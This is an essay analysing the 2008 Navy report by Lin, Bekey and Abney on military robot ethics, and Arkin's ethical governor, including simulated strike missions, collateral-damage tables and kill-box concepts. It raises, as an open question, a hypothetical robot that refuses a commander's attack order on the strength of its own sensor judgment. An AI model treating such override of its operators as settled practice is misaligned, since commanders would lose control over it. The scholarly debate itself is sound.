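# Bounded Morality for Military Robots in Lin, Bekey and Abney's Work

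## The 2008 Navy report and the ideas it started from

Armed forces use robots for scouting, bomb disposal, guard duty and, in some cases, shooting. Before a military can responsibly use an armed robot, someone must decide how much morality the robot itself needs. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) argued that it need not be a full moral agent, one that can make moral judgments in any situation, act on them and be held responsible for the result. They thought it enough, for the foreseeable future, that the robot behaves well in the situations it was designed for and that its commanders keep it out of others. The roboticist Ronald Arkin calls this limited good conduct "bounded morality", a phrase Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had used earlier in *Why Machine Ethics?*

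Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote the report at the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, which Lin directed. Bekey had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, and Abney taught philosophy. The Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science funder, paid for the work. They finished the report in December 2008, and the group published it the following February. The accompanying press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), lists three outside consultants: the philosophers Colin Allen and Peter Asaro, and Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics center.

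The preface also thanks Arkin, several people from the armed services, and two critics of military robots, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. Both critics had objected that robots would reduce the losses of the side that owns them and so make its leaders more willing to start a war. Among these advisers, Allen and Wallach influenced the report most. Lin and colleagues credit them for much of the chapter on programming morality, and the report reuses some of their wording. For example, the remark that building a moral machine is a problem of "moral psychology, not moral calculation" appears in both the 2006 paper and the 2008 report.

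Lin and colleagues called their work a preliminary investigation. They wanted policymakers, soldiers, scientists and the public to think about the risks early, and said openly that they did not want to slow the research down. They worried about a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Congress had added urgency by setting targets for a third of deep-strike aircraft to fly without crews by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles to drive without them by 2015. Yet the Defense Department's own plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 never used the word "ethics". Lin and colleagues presumed that development would go ahead. That is a natural assumption in a study the Navy paid for, but it makes the inquiry focus more on how to make an armed robot acceptable than on whether anyone should build one.

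The argument depends partly on how Lin and colleagues define a robot. They define it as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means something more deliberative than a mechanical response. The Predator aircraft qualifies even with a remote operator, because it does some of its own navigating, but a toy car on a tethered control does not. A land mine doesn't qualify either, because it senses weight and acts by exploding but has only a pressure switch in between. They point out that if a mine were a robot, a trip wire would be one too.

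Lin and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity of a machine, once someone has switched it on, to operate in the real world without outside control for extended periods, at least in some areas of its work. Philosophers usually mean more by the word. For Kant, an autonomous person chooses ends as well as means, and can deserve praise or blame for the choice. Lin and colleagues deliberately set aside free will, personhood and moral responsibility because they think a discussion of human-made machines can do without them. They even allow that a land mine, which is not a robot, may be autonomous, though nobody thinks a mine has a will or deserves blame.

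### Armed robots in 2008

A person fired the weapons on most of the armed robots in service at the time. SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle that could carry a machine gun, drove itself to a map position, but a soldier fired its weapon from a safe distance. Predator and Reaper aircraft flew themselves towards coordinates in Afghanistan, and an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to release a missile.

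The Phalanx was an exception. This gun stands on a ship's deck and fires at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Its radars search for and track incoming objects, and its computer rates the threat, aims the gun, fires, and checks whether the shots destroyed the target. In fully automatic mode, no human takes part in any of these steps. Lin and colleagues stress that the Navy's gun worked this way only as a last line of defence against incoming threats and was not used to seek out enemies.

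The Phalanx is tolerable, then, largely because of where it is used. The US Army took a version of the same gun ashore in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. It worked in much the same way, but civilians lived nearby, and fragments of a destroyed rocket could land on them. The move created a moral problem that had been absent on the open sea, even though the gun's program was no worse.

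South Korea had a machine that went further, since its targets were people. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. It could spot a person by starlight, and either a soldier or the robot itself could fire its machine gun. The robot did not have to tell friend from foe, because the military presumed that anyone entering the zone was an enemy. That presumption is a moral judgment that people made before the robot was switched on, and it is debatable, since it would also count a defector walking south as an enemy.

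### The rules for soldiers

Lin and colleagues based their code of conduct for military robots on one that soldiers already have, the laws of war. These are the international rules on when and how force may be used in armed conflict. States have built them up since the first Geneva Convention of 1864, and they cover the decision to go to war, the fighting itself and its aftermath. Lin and colleagues concentrate on the fighting, because robots were unlikely to be making the decision to go to war any time soon. Human soldiers' conduct is also judged separately from that decision. An American soldier who took part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai committed a war crime whether or not the Vietnam War was just.

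Rules of engagement are narrower than the laws of war. They are orders from a military authority on when and how force may be used on a given mission. For example, they might allow troops to shoot across a border at visible attackers on one mission and forbid it on another. The laws of war take precedence over such orders, and an order can violate them. Lin and colleagues think an order arguably does so if it permits troops to fire into a country with which they are not at war, at attackers who are aiming at somebody else. The laws of war change slowly, but someone would have to load a robot's rules of engagement for each mission.

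Within the laws of war, two duties bear most directly on a robot with a gun. Discrimination is the duty to tell combatants from noncombatants and never to target the latter intentionally. A commander may attack an enemy base even though cooks and doctors work there, but may not aim at the building where they sleep. The word "intentionally" is essential, since a flat ban on harming civilians would rule out every war anyone has fought. To mark the line, Lin and colleagues use the doctrine of double effect, an old principle from natural-law ethics. It permits an act that will foreseeably do harm if four conditions hold:

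- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The good result does not come about by means of the harm.
- The good is large enough to make up for the harm.
- The person acting does not intend the harm.

Proportionality is the duty to use no more force, and cause no more incidental harm, than the military aim warrants. An army may use artillery shells to drive an enemy off a hillside, for example, but not a nuclear weapon that would kill everything for miles around. Lin and colleagues could easily imagine a robot that, after testing, worked out the least force needed at least as well as a person can, and they expected discrimination to be the harder of the two duties. They had no experiment to support this, and the hillside is a very easy case. Military lawyers mostly use the term for a harder comparison, between expected civilian deaths and expected military gain, which have no common unit for a computer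 to count in.

### How much morality a machine can have

The vocabulary for grading a machine's morality comes from Wallach and Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* appeared shortly before the Navy report. The book built on their 2006 paper with Iva Smit, a consultant with a doctorate in psychology. The three disagreed about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but they agreed that engineers need not wait for the answer, because the task was to get machines to act *as if* they were moral agents.

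Allen and colleagues explained why the task was urgent by comparing a robot to a toaster. A robot that does harm in ignorance may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but it still hurts people. They argued that, to do little harm, a complex machine has to recognise harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly.

Wallach and Allen distinguish three levels of machine morality. The lowest is operational morality, in which the designers have foreseen every situation the machine will meet and fixed the right response to each. The machine assesses nothing, and its conduct is attributable entirely to the people who built and deployed it. The middle level is functional morality, in which the machine itself can assess moral considerations and respond to them. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives Wallach and Allen's own test for this level,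 which is whether an agent monitors and adjusts its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. The top level is full moral agency. Many philosophers and lawyers think it requires sentience and free will, and they tie it to responsibility.

The levels are based on two dimensions, a machine's autonomy and its sensitivity to moral considerations. A machine can have much more of one than the other. The driverless trains of 2006 ran without a driver's help but were, as Allen and colleagues put it, "ethically oblivious", and the Phalanx is similar. Other tools advise people but do not act on their own. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* mentions one that coaches medical staff on obtaining informed consent. It constantly deals with moral considerations but has almost no autonomy. A full moral agent would have to score high on both dimensions.

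Lin and colleagues give three reasons why operational morality, though safer and far easier to build, is not enough for many robots. First, robots are becoming more autonomous. Second, they will face situations their designers did not anticipate, either because their surroundings are complicated or because somebody uses them for a job they were not designed to do. Third, the technology has grown so complex that its engineers cannot predict how a robot will respond to new inputs. Wallach and Allen thought full moral agency for machines might be "a long way off", in a passage quoted on LessWrong's *Machine Ethics* page, but held that work on functional morality had to start already.

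A battlefield robot is hard to place on this scale. It needs only operational morality if it stays within the cases its designers foresaw. But nobody can judge in advance who in a crowded street is a fighter and who is a farmer, and a robot that makes this judgment on the spot is doing at least some of what functional morality involves.

The reviewer of *Moral Machines* doubted that human ethics was the right model, because it is general-purpose and a morality for a special-purpose robot might be more tractable. The reviewer compared such robots to dogs, which people trust to follow some rules under some temptations while the owner remains responsible. The term for the middle level is still in use, however. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, applies it to machines of limited moral ability. Graff concludes that full moral competence is unlikely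 in a machine, but that limited systems may be feasible in restricted domains where moral sensitivity matters less.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Allen and colleagues introduced "bounded morality" while describing how an engineer might treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, some as specific as a speed limit and others as broad as a ban on harming people. The machine would behave inoffensively as long as the situations it met fitted the constraints its designers had predicted. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* also applies the phrase to human beings, with a reference to the economist Herbert Simon, because people make moral decisions by rules of thumb instead of endless calculation. In that second use, the bound comes from limited brainpower rather than from the limits of a designer's foresight.

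In a top-down approach, the designer writes the constraints in beforehand by turning a moral theory or a list of rules into a program. The standards are then explicit, but rules conflict, and a robot may not recognise when one applies. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot under orders to prevent harm that sees a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from experience, somewhat as a child does, by trying things and receiving rewards for good conduct. Such a machine can adapt, but someone still has to define good conduct well enough to reward it, and in a truly new situation the machine has no rule to follow. A hybrid approach combines rules set in advance with learning. Lin and colleagues preferred it because they think people acquire morals that way, through inherited dispositions and a long upbringing. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral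 Machines* (2009), also wanted to combine the two, and added that in many situations a machine would need something like emotions and social skill.

The case against relying on rules alone was not settled. Wallach and Allen had judged top-down theories unworkable for real-time decisions, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cited two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, who had written the doctrine of double effect into a logic program that could explain its choices in a form people can follow. Learning was the weaker half of any hybrid of rules and learning in 2008, and Lin and colleagues expected it to stay rudimentary for the immediate future. They could specify the rules for a military robot, however, and proposed taking them from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

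## The argument for confining a robot's ethics to its mission

Lin and colleagues never set out their case for a limited robot morality in one place. Parts of it appear in their introduction, in their chapters on programming morality and on the laws of war, and in their conclusions. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A military robot has to behave better than human soldiers do. It does not have to be infallible.
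2. Robots for specific military tasks will arrive long before general-purpose ones.
3. For a specific task, designers can list the moral rules that matter.
4. Armed forces already have such rules in writing, in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A robot that obeys them will come close enough to behaving morally.
5. People must therefore keep the robot in situations where those rules are enough.

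The last step requires that the robot behave well inside the boundary and that somebody keep it there. The first is mostly a job for engineers, and the second is a job for commanders. A robot could pass every test its engineers devise and still kill the wrong people because an officer who was short of troops sent it into a market town. Lin and colleagues, in a single sentence, recommend both giving the robot a "virtuous partial character" and making sure it enters only situations that suit that character. But they devote a chapter to the character and little more than a paragraph to the places where an armed robot might be safe to use.

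### Better than soldiers

The first premise, which comes from Arkin, is that engineers should aim for a machine that commits fewer war crimes than people do. Lin and colleagues agreed, and they thought this a low standard given how soldiers behave. The argument needs this premise because if a robot had to be perfect, no partial morality would be enough. Any boundary would eventually let in a case that its designers missed.

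Lin, Bekey and Abney state the standard in three different ways. In the introduction, the robot must do better than humans. In the conclusions, it must act "at least as ethically" as human soldiers, and in the chapter on risk, its mistakes must be, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. The difference matters because a robot exactly as dangerous as a soldier benefits the army, which no longer has to risk a soldier, but makes the civilians it encounters no safer.

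Comparing a robot with the average soldier can also mislead. A robot that occasionally shoots someone who is surrendering might still have a better overall record, because it never loots or takes revenge. For a robot with one narrow job, the fair comparison is with soldiers doing that job. Sentries guarding a quiet fence probably commit fewer crimes than infantry in a hostile city, so a sentry robot that improved on the infantry's record could still be worse than the sentries it replaced.

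Lin and colleagues suggest that once a robot can tell fighters from civilians as well as a human operator can, the laws of war might permit or even require commanders to use it.

### Narrow tasks and written rules

The second premise is that robots for particular jobs will come before general-purpose ones, which Lin and colleagues thought were far off. Their examples of such jobs were patrolling borders, patrolling urban areas, and using lethal force on a carefully circumscribed battlefield. A general-purpose robot might need a broad theory of ethics to cover everything it could do.

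The urban patrol doesn't belong on that list. It is a single job, but a robot doing it would meet funerals, traffic accidents, drunks, and teenagers with toy guns. The third premise, that designers can list the relevant rules, holds only if the robot faces a narrow range of situations, and a specific task does not guarantee that.

The premise is plausible where the range really is narrow. Sceptics about rule-based ethics say that no finite set of rules can guarantee good behaviour, and Lin and colleagues take this seriously, "at least where the set of possible behaviors is large or practically unlimited". The objection is much weaker when there are only a few possible situations and a few possible responses, and this is the best reason in their report for confining a robot.

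The fourth premise supplies the rules. Engineers are good at building to a clear specification, and nobody has one for moral behaviour in general, but armed forces work under treaties and military codes. Lin and colleagues use these as a proxy for morality, so they don't have to settle whether general moral principles exist or exactly how law relates to morality. They can also leave open whether ethics is relative to a culture, because an American military robot would follow the American military's code either way. They think the line between legal and illegal acts in war reasonably approximates the line between right and wrong.

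A later essay, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, gives another reason to think that a written code suits weapons. Health-care robots in Saudi Arabia might properly have different habits from American ones about touching patients or viewing them unveiled. But both countries have ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions, so weapons designers have an agreed standard that designers of health-care robots lack.

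However, the agreement is about principles, and a program needs something more exact. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot under orders to minimise collateral damage may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die as well, or if the attack will do $10 million of unnecessary damage. A robot may need a numerical threshold, and the rules do not supply one. They also concede that people can dispute how to read the law in a particular case, and that conflicts between duties call for the more general moral principles that the proxy was supposed to let engineers do without.

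Sometimes a robot creates a problem by following a clear rule. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are known to hide. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls, and it refuses because its rules require it to minimise civilian casualties. The robot may have better information about the house than the commander does, but an army also depends on people following legitimate orders. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the order or the robot's refusal should prevail.

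Human soldiers have the same gaps in their instructions, but officers know that no code covers everything and leave the rest to the soldier's judgment. A robot that has only the code has no such judgment. The fifth step therefore has to exclude both unforeseen situations and foreseen ones in which the rules are vague or conflict. Somebody must identify those foreseen situations beforehand.

### A virtuous partial character

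In the long run, Lin and colleagues wanted a robot to do more than obey rules. They thought a purely rule-bound machine could do horrible things precisely because it followed its rules. One of their examples uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which in one version forbid a robot to do anything it knows will harm a human. A criminal could get around this by having one robot place the dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, so that none of them knew what it was helping to do. Having a robot calculate consequences instead would take an impossible amount of computing, and could lead it to recommend executing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

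Lin, Bekey and Abney also objected to relying on learning alone. A learning system does best when it has one clear goal, while a battlefield robot has several goals and confusing information. A trained neural network also provides no explanation of its actions. Some theorists had proposed making machines basically altruistic and letting them learn how to act on that altruism, but this suits an army badly because armies want their robots to kill some people.

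Lin and colleagues thought the most promising hybrid of rules and learning was based on virtue ethics. This tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, asks what kind of character an agent has rather than which rule applies to an act. Aristotle held that people acquire virtues through practice, which several theorists had likened to the training of neural networks. Designers could also use the virtues from the top down, as patterns for evaluating and explaining the robot's actions. The resulting robot should be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart, "including in situations unforeseen by its programmers".

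Virtue ethics suits a limited machine because many virtues belong to a role. Lin and colleagues borrow the philosopher Robert Solomon's example of good eyesight, which is a virtue in a rifleman but matters much less in an auditor. A sentry robot that has the virtues of a sentry can therefore lack those of a parent or a judge without having a defective character. Lin and colleagues also expect virtues to make a robot's conduct stable, so that officers can rely on it.

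Their next example, a hitman, is more awkward. Having no conscience might look like a virtue in a hitman if one considers only the job. Lin and colleagues reply that a true virtue must also contribute to human flourishing overall. That is a good answer for a person, who has a life outside the job and can ask whether the job is worth doing. A robot with a partial character has nothing outside its job, so the people who design its role have to ask that question for it.

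None of this could be built in 2008, as Lin and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that, for the time being, a military robot's virtuous character would probably consist of steadfast obedience to the laws of war and the rules of engagement programmed into it. But they had just criticised relying on obedience to rules. One of their reasons for turning to virtue ethics was the view, common among contemporary ethicists, that nobody can state moral rules so that a person without virtue would apply them correctly. If that is true, a robot without virtue cannot be trusted to apply the laws of war correctly either.

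The interim plan can work only if the robot is confined to its mission. A machine with no virtue might still apply a rule correctly in a few very clear cases, provided that it never meets any others. Confinement therefore matters even more in the interim plan than in the long-term one, where a virtuous robot is supposed to cope with some surprises.

Lin and colleagues suggest combining the two plans by dividing the robot's program. One part could revise itself and learn better means to its goals, while the other, containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement, would stay fixed. This is sensible as far as it goes, but a fixed ban on shooting civilians does not protect them if the robot has learned an unreliable way to tell them from fighters.

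*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* develops the same idea with more confidence. It proposes adding habits, learned by neural networks, to the coded rules that Arkin favours, somewhat as parents bring up a child. Arkin objects that a trained network is a black box, so its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do and the robot cannot reconstruct a justification for its choice. The paper replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they mostly rationalise their moral choices after making them. That may be a fair point about moral agents in general, but it is a poor defence of a confined robot, because a commander who cannot predict the robot's behaviour doesn't know where it is safe to send it.

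### The sentry and the kill box

The South Korean sentry gun shows how much a boundary can simplify a robot's task. When the gun is in automatic mode and someone walks into the demilitarized zone, the robot only has to detect the person and keep the gun trained on them. Because the army already has a presumption about anyone who crosses the boundary, the robot doesn't have to make the judgment that Lin and colleagues considered hardest for a machine.

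Guarding an ordinary building is a much harder case. Lin and colleagues imagine future robots guarding the gates of factories and government buildings, where they would challenge visitors, check their fingerprints and perhaps shoot an intruder who refused to stop. They ask when a robot doing even this apparently simple job may use lethal force, and what happens if it confuses two people.

The presumption in the Korean zone settles only who is a combatant. It does not settle whether the person is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, both of which Lin and colleagues say elsewhere that a robot has to recognise. An enemy soldier who crosses the line with his hands up is still an enemy, but the laws of war protect him. The presumption also doesn't settle how much force is necessary or whether a warning would have been enough. If a gun fires at everyone it detects, its owners have made all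 these judgments in advance, always in favour of shooting.

People must decide whether the presumption that trespassers are enemies is fair, and then make it reliable enough to act on. Lin and colleagues would accept armed robots on a guarded perimeter only if everyone knows that trespassers will count as enemies, and if barriers or other safeguards would stop someone like a child from wandering in. On those terms, they say, the risk to noncombatants seems no different from the risk of using guard dogs to protect property. The comparison understates the danger of a robot armed with a machine gun.

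They take their other example, the "kill box", from Noel Sharkey. This is an area of heavy fighting where the rules of engagement are looser and commanders presume that civilians have fled. Friendly troops must stay out or be easy to identify, perhaps by wearing a sensor. As in the Korean zone, the robot can treat the people it finds as targets. Lin and colleagues also see the kill box as a place where armies could test and improve their first combat robots.

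The presumption is much weaker in a kill box, where people become targets by staying where they are, than in the demilitarized zone, where they become targets by crossing a line that has been there since 1953. Some of those who stay will be fighters, but others may be too old or ill to leave, or may not have heard the warning. Officers also have to draw the box during a battle, using whatever information they have, and civilians may come back once the shooting dies down. Somebody has to judge whether the area is empty and how long it will stay empty. The robot cannot correct a mistake in that judgment, because the purpose of the box was to spare it from having to check.

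For this reason it helps to limit a robot's use of force as well as where it operates. Lin and colleagues also mention robots that would target only weapons or other machines, an idea from John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, and robots that would carry only non-lethal weapons until they had proved reliable. Critics doubted that a robot could reliably tell a weapon from something harmless. A limit on force still helps when the limit on place has failed, because a civilian who everyone thought had left would be more likely to survive.

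*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* makes a similar comparison with a newer weapon, Britain's Brimstone missile, which has an autonomous mode in which it picks its own target within a delimited field of fire. According to the essay, the missile needs only to distinguish categories of vehicle, such as battle tanks and passenger cars, whereas an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions. The essay proposes that government experts specify what each kind of weapon must be able to recognise, and that states test for it in the legal reviews already required by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, states must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", which is the right test for a machine that may be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. But a review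 takes place before the weapon is in use, and commanders would still have to respect the weapon's limits.

### Whether a boundary answers Wallach and Allen

The three reasons Lin and colleagues took from Wallach and Allen for going beyond operational morality also count against their own interim plan. The plan keeps the robot close to operational morality, with its pre-set responses, and tries to use the robot only in situations where those responses are good enough. This answers some of the reasons but only postpones others.

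The argument is strongest against the worry that robots will meet things their designers did not anticipate. A fenced strip of land or the open sea contains fewer surprises than a city, and commanders can forbid uses the robot was not designed for. This answer holds only while commanders enforce the ban and the surroundings stay simple.

Confining a robot to its mission partly answers the worry that engineers cannot predict how a complex machine will respond to new inputs. A confined robot gets fewer new inputs, but its program is no easier to understand. Lin and colleagues point out that teams of programmers write millions of lines of code, that no single member knows all of it, and that the parts may interact in ways nobody has tested. A robot that learns is even harder to predict because, as they say, if engineers could predict what it would learn, they would simply program it in.

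A boundary can only postpone the problem of robots' growing autonomy. Lin and colleagues expected armed forces to use autonomous robots for a broad array of purposes as computer scientists built more sophisticated systems. Each time a military widens the boundary, it brings back cases that the written rules do not settle, and the robot again needs some moral judgment. Wallach and his co-authors warned in 2008, in a passage that Lin and colleagues quote, that scientists must recognise the limits of what they can build so that military planners do not rely on the technology inappropriately. That warning supports confinement for now, but it also implies that planners should widen the boundary only when the robot's abilities have grown, not merely because the army has more work for it.

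Lin, Bekey and Abney cut most of the proposal's detail when they shortened it for *Robots in War* (2009). They kept the better-than-soldiers standard and wrote that engineers need only make a robot obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or act ethically "in limited situations". They left out the kill box, the guarded perimeter and the virtuous partial character, and replaced their argument for virtue ethics with a remark that a hybrid theory might be necessary. They described the paper as a broad survey and referred readers to the full report, so they probably made the cuts to save space, not because they had changed their minds. But the paper contains almost nothing about how an army could keep a robot within those limited situations.

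## Arkin's bounded morality and the ethical governor

Ronald Arkin directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which designed the ethical governor with funding from the US Army. The governor is software that checks each lethal action a robot is about to take and can block it. Its rules can include the boundary of the mission, so the robot itself helps enforce that limit.

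### What Arkin meant by the phrase

Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote about bounded morality in 2006, and Arkin used the phrase in slightly different ways over the years. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin listed real-time reasoning "for bounded morality using modal logics" among the unsolved problems. Modal logics are formal systems for reasoning about what is possible or necessary, and one branch deals with what is obligatory or forbidden. The problem was to turn treaties into something a robot could reason with during a fight.

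Around 2013, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin explained "bounded morality" as "narrow, highly situation-specific conditions", which describes the battlefield rather than the robot. He cited Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for it. In a short article opposing a ban on autonomous weapons, Arkin (2015) properly defined the term as adherence to moral standards within the situations a system has been designed for, and cited the 2006 paper.

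A robot meets the 2015 definition by behaving properly on its mission, whether or not it does any moral reasoning. The definition does not specify what the robot should do if it ends up in a situation outside that mission.

Lin and colleagues seem never to use the phrase "bounded morality" in their report, but they express the idea when they write that a robot might only need to act ethically "in the specific situations in which the robot is to be deployed". Arkin limits the robot's morality to the situations its designers had in mind, while Lin and colleagues limit it to the situations commanders actually send it into. These are the same only if commanders use the robot as its designers intended.

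### How the governor works

Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It only checks lethal actions the software has chosen and proposes none itself.

In simplified notation, let P be the set of all responses the robot could make in a situation, L the lethal ones, and E the lethal ones that its rules permit, so that E ⊆ L ⊆ P. Suppose the control software proposes a lethal response r. The governor allows r if r ∈ E. Otherwise, it replaces r with a null response, meaning the robot does not fire, and tells the operator which rule blocked r.

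Nobody could list the members of E in advance, so the designers write constraints instead. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations to use force come from the rules of engagement alone. The laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, where any change requires a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement go into a short-term memory for each mission. A lethal response belongs to E only if it passes four checks:

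1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception system labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a certainty λ, which must reach a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
2. The response breaks none of the active prohibitions.
3. At least one active obligation calls for the attack.
4. The expected harm to civilians and their property is acceptable given the military importance of the target.

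The third check makes the robot more restrained than a soldier. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant if no rule protects that person, but the robot also needs a rule that requires it to shoot. The check restrains the robot less if officers write these obligations broadly, and one obligation in Arkin's demonstration was simply to engage enemy convoys.

For the fourth check, the program starts with the most effective weapon on board. It tries every position from which that weapon would destroy the target, rejects those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated death and damage. It then compares that estimate with a table that ranks targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity. The collateral damage allowed ranges from none at level 1 to a high level at level 5. If the estimate is too high, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon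 is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

This table sets the kind of threshold that Lin and colleagues thought a robot might need, but Arkin's team made up its values for the demonstration. Someone still has to decide what values the program should use.

### Two simulated missions

The laboratory tested its prototype in a simulator and described two missions in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs searched for enemy forces in an area with two designated kill zones. The rules of engagement forbade attacks outside these zones. The researchers set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

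On the first mission, the aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The control software proposed an attack. The governor had among its facts that the aircraft had identified the target, that the target was in the kill zone, and that it was close to a cultural landmark. One prohibition, which the researchers derived from the protection of cultural property in the laws of war, had this logical form:

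TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both parts were true, so the prohibition applied. The proposed attack was outside E, and the aircraft did not fire.

On the second mission, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out every attack, and the obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected bomb release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building and found one that spared both. It permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die, because the table allowed a little collateral damage for a target of that importance.

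The governor did what its designers intended both times, which is evidence that a program can apply a few clear rules to a clear description of a scene. However, the researchers had supplied most of that description. The mission data marked the kill zones and landmarks, the taxi was clearly identifiable, and the weapons' blast radii and chances of success were hypothetical. The demonstration also skipped the hardest step, because the researchers assumed that a robot would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians and estimate its own certainty. They gave no error rate and did not compare the governor with human pilots. Arkin later described the work as "baby-steps" and said it was not ready for the field.

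The missions also show that defining a kill zone may not be enough to keep civilians safe. Civilians are supposed to have left a kill box, but one simulated kill zone contained a working hospital and a full apartment building. The governor could check that the convoy was inside the zone, but it needed other rules to protect the civilians there.

### The case that robots could outdo soldiers

Arkin gave six reasons for thinking that robots could behave better than soldiers:

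- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may eventually have better sensors than a person, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.
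- It can combine information from many sources much faster than a person.
- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their crimes.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relied heavily on a survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's Office published in November 2006. These are some of the figures he reported:

| Survey item | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
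| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to report mistreating noncombatants. Lin and colleagues cite the same survey as a reason to develop military robots, and add that a second survey in 2008 had similar results.

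These are bad numbers, and the finding about anger gives some support to Arkin's argument about emotion. But a survey of soldiers can only provide the standard a robot has to beat, not evidence of whether any robot would beat it.

It also measures the wrong failures for this purpose. "Mistreating" a noncombatant meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. The main danger from an armed robot is that it will mistake a civilian for a fighter, and the figures Arkin quotes do not measure how often soldiers make that mistake. Without error rates for both soldiers and robots, nobody can say which would kill fewer civilians.

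Nearly a third of the troops had met situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their ethical training, and this is also a problem for Arkin's case. A robot would presumably meet situations that its written rules did not cover. When no obligation applies, the governor keeps the robot from shooting. That is usually safer for civilians, but it does not help if the right response is to do something else, such as calling a medic.

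Arkin also lists causes of war crimes that have little to do with a soldier's temperament, including unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, and pressure from superiors for a high body count. Replacing the soldier would not remove these causes. A commander who wants a high body count could lower the certainty threshold or assign minor targets a high military necessity, and the governor would apply those numbers.

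Human feeling can also hold soldiers back. Arkin cites S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American infantrymen interviewed after fighting in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure, but if it is even partly right, a machine without emotions would lack feelings that restrain soldiers as well as those that tempt them to do wrong.

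The idea of a robot as witness seems the best supported of the six, since so many troops would not commit to reporting a comrade. It also least requires a weapon, because an unarmed robot with a camera could do the job. However, Lin and colleagues worried that soldiers who knew a machine was recording them might trust each other less.

### Double intention and self-defence

Lin and colleagues wanted their report to complement Arkin's technical work. They adopted his standard of doing better than soldiers and added a discussion of ethical theories, legal liability and acceptable risk, which an architecture lacks. Their proposal to let a robot learn better means while its laws of war stay fixed also fits his design fairly well, since the governor can check the output of almost any kind of control software. They examined more critically two of his ideas about how much danger a robot should accept.

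The first is the principle of double intention, which Arkin took from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer extended the doctrine of double effect by requiring soldiers to intend to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians, even at greater risk to themselves. Arkin thought robots could do this better than people, who are understandably reluctant to risk their lives for strangers.

Lin and colleagues find this promising but ask how much risk the principle requires soldiers to take. An army might be allowed to use precision weapons from a safe distance, or its soldiers might have to fight at close quarters to be surer of whom they are hitting. Walzer appeals to "due care", an idea from liability law, but Lin and colleagues object that it gives no clear answer. Using a robot removes soldiers' reluctance to take that risk, but it doesn't settle how much care is due. If anything, the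 standard should rise when only a machine is at risk, because an army then has much less excuse for not getting closer or waiting longer.

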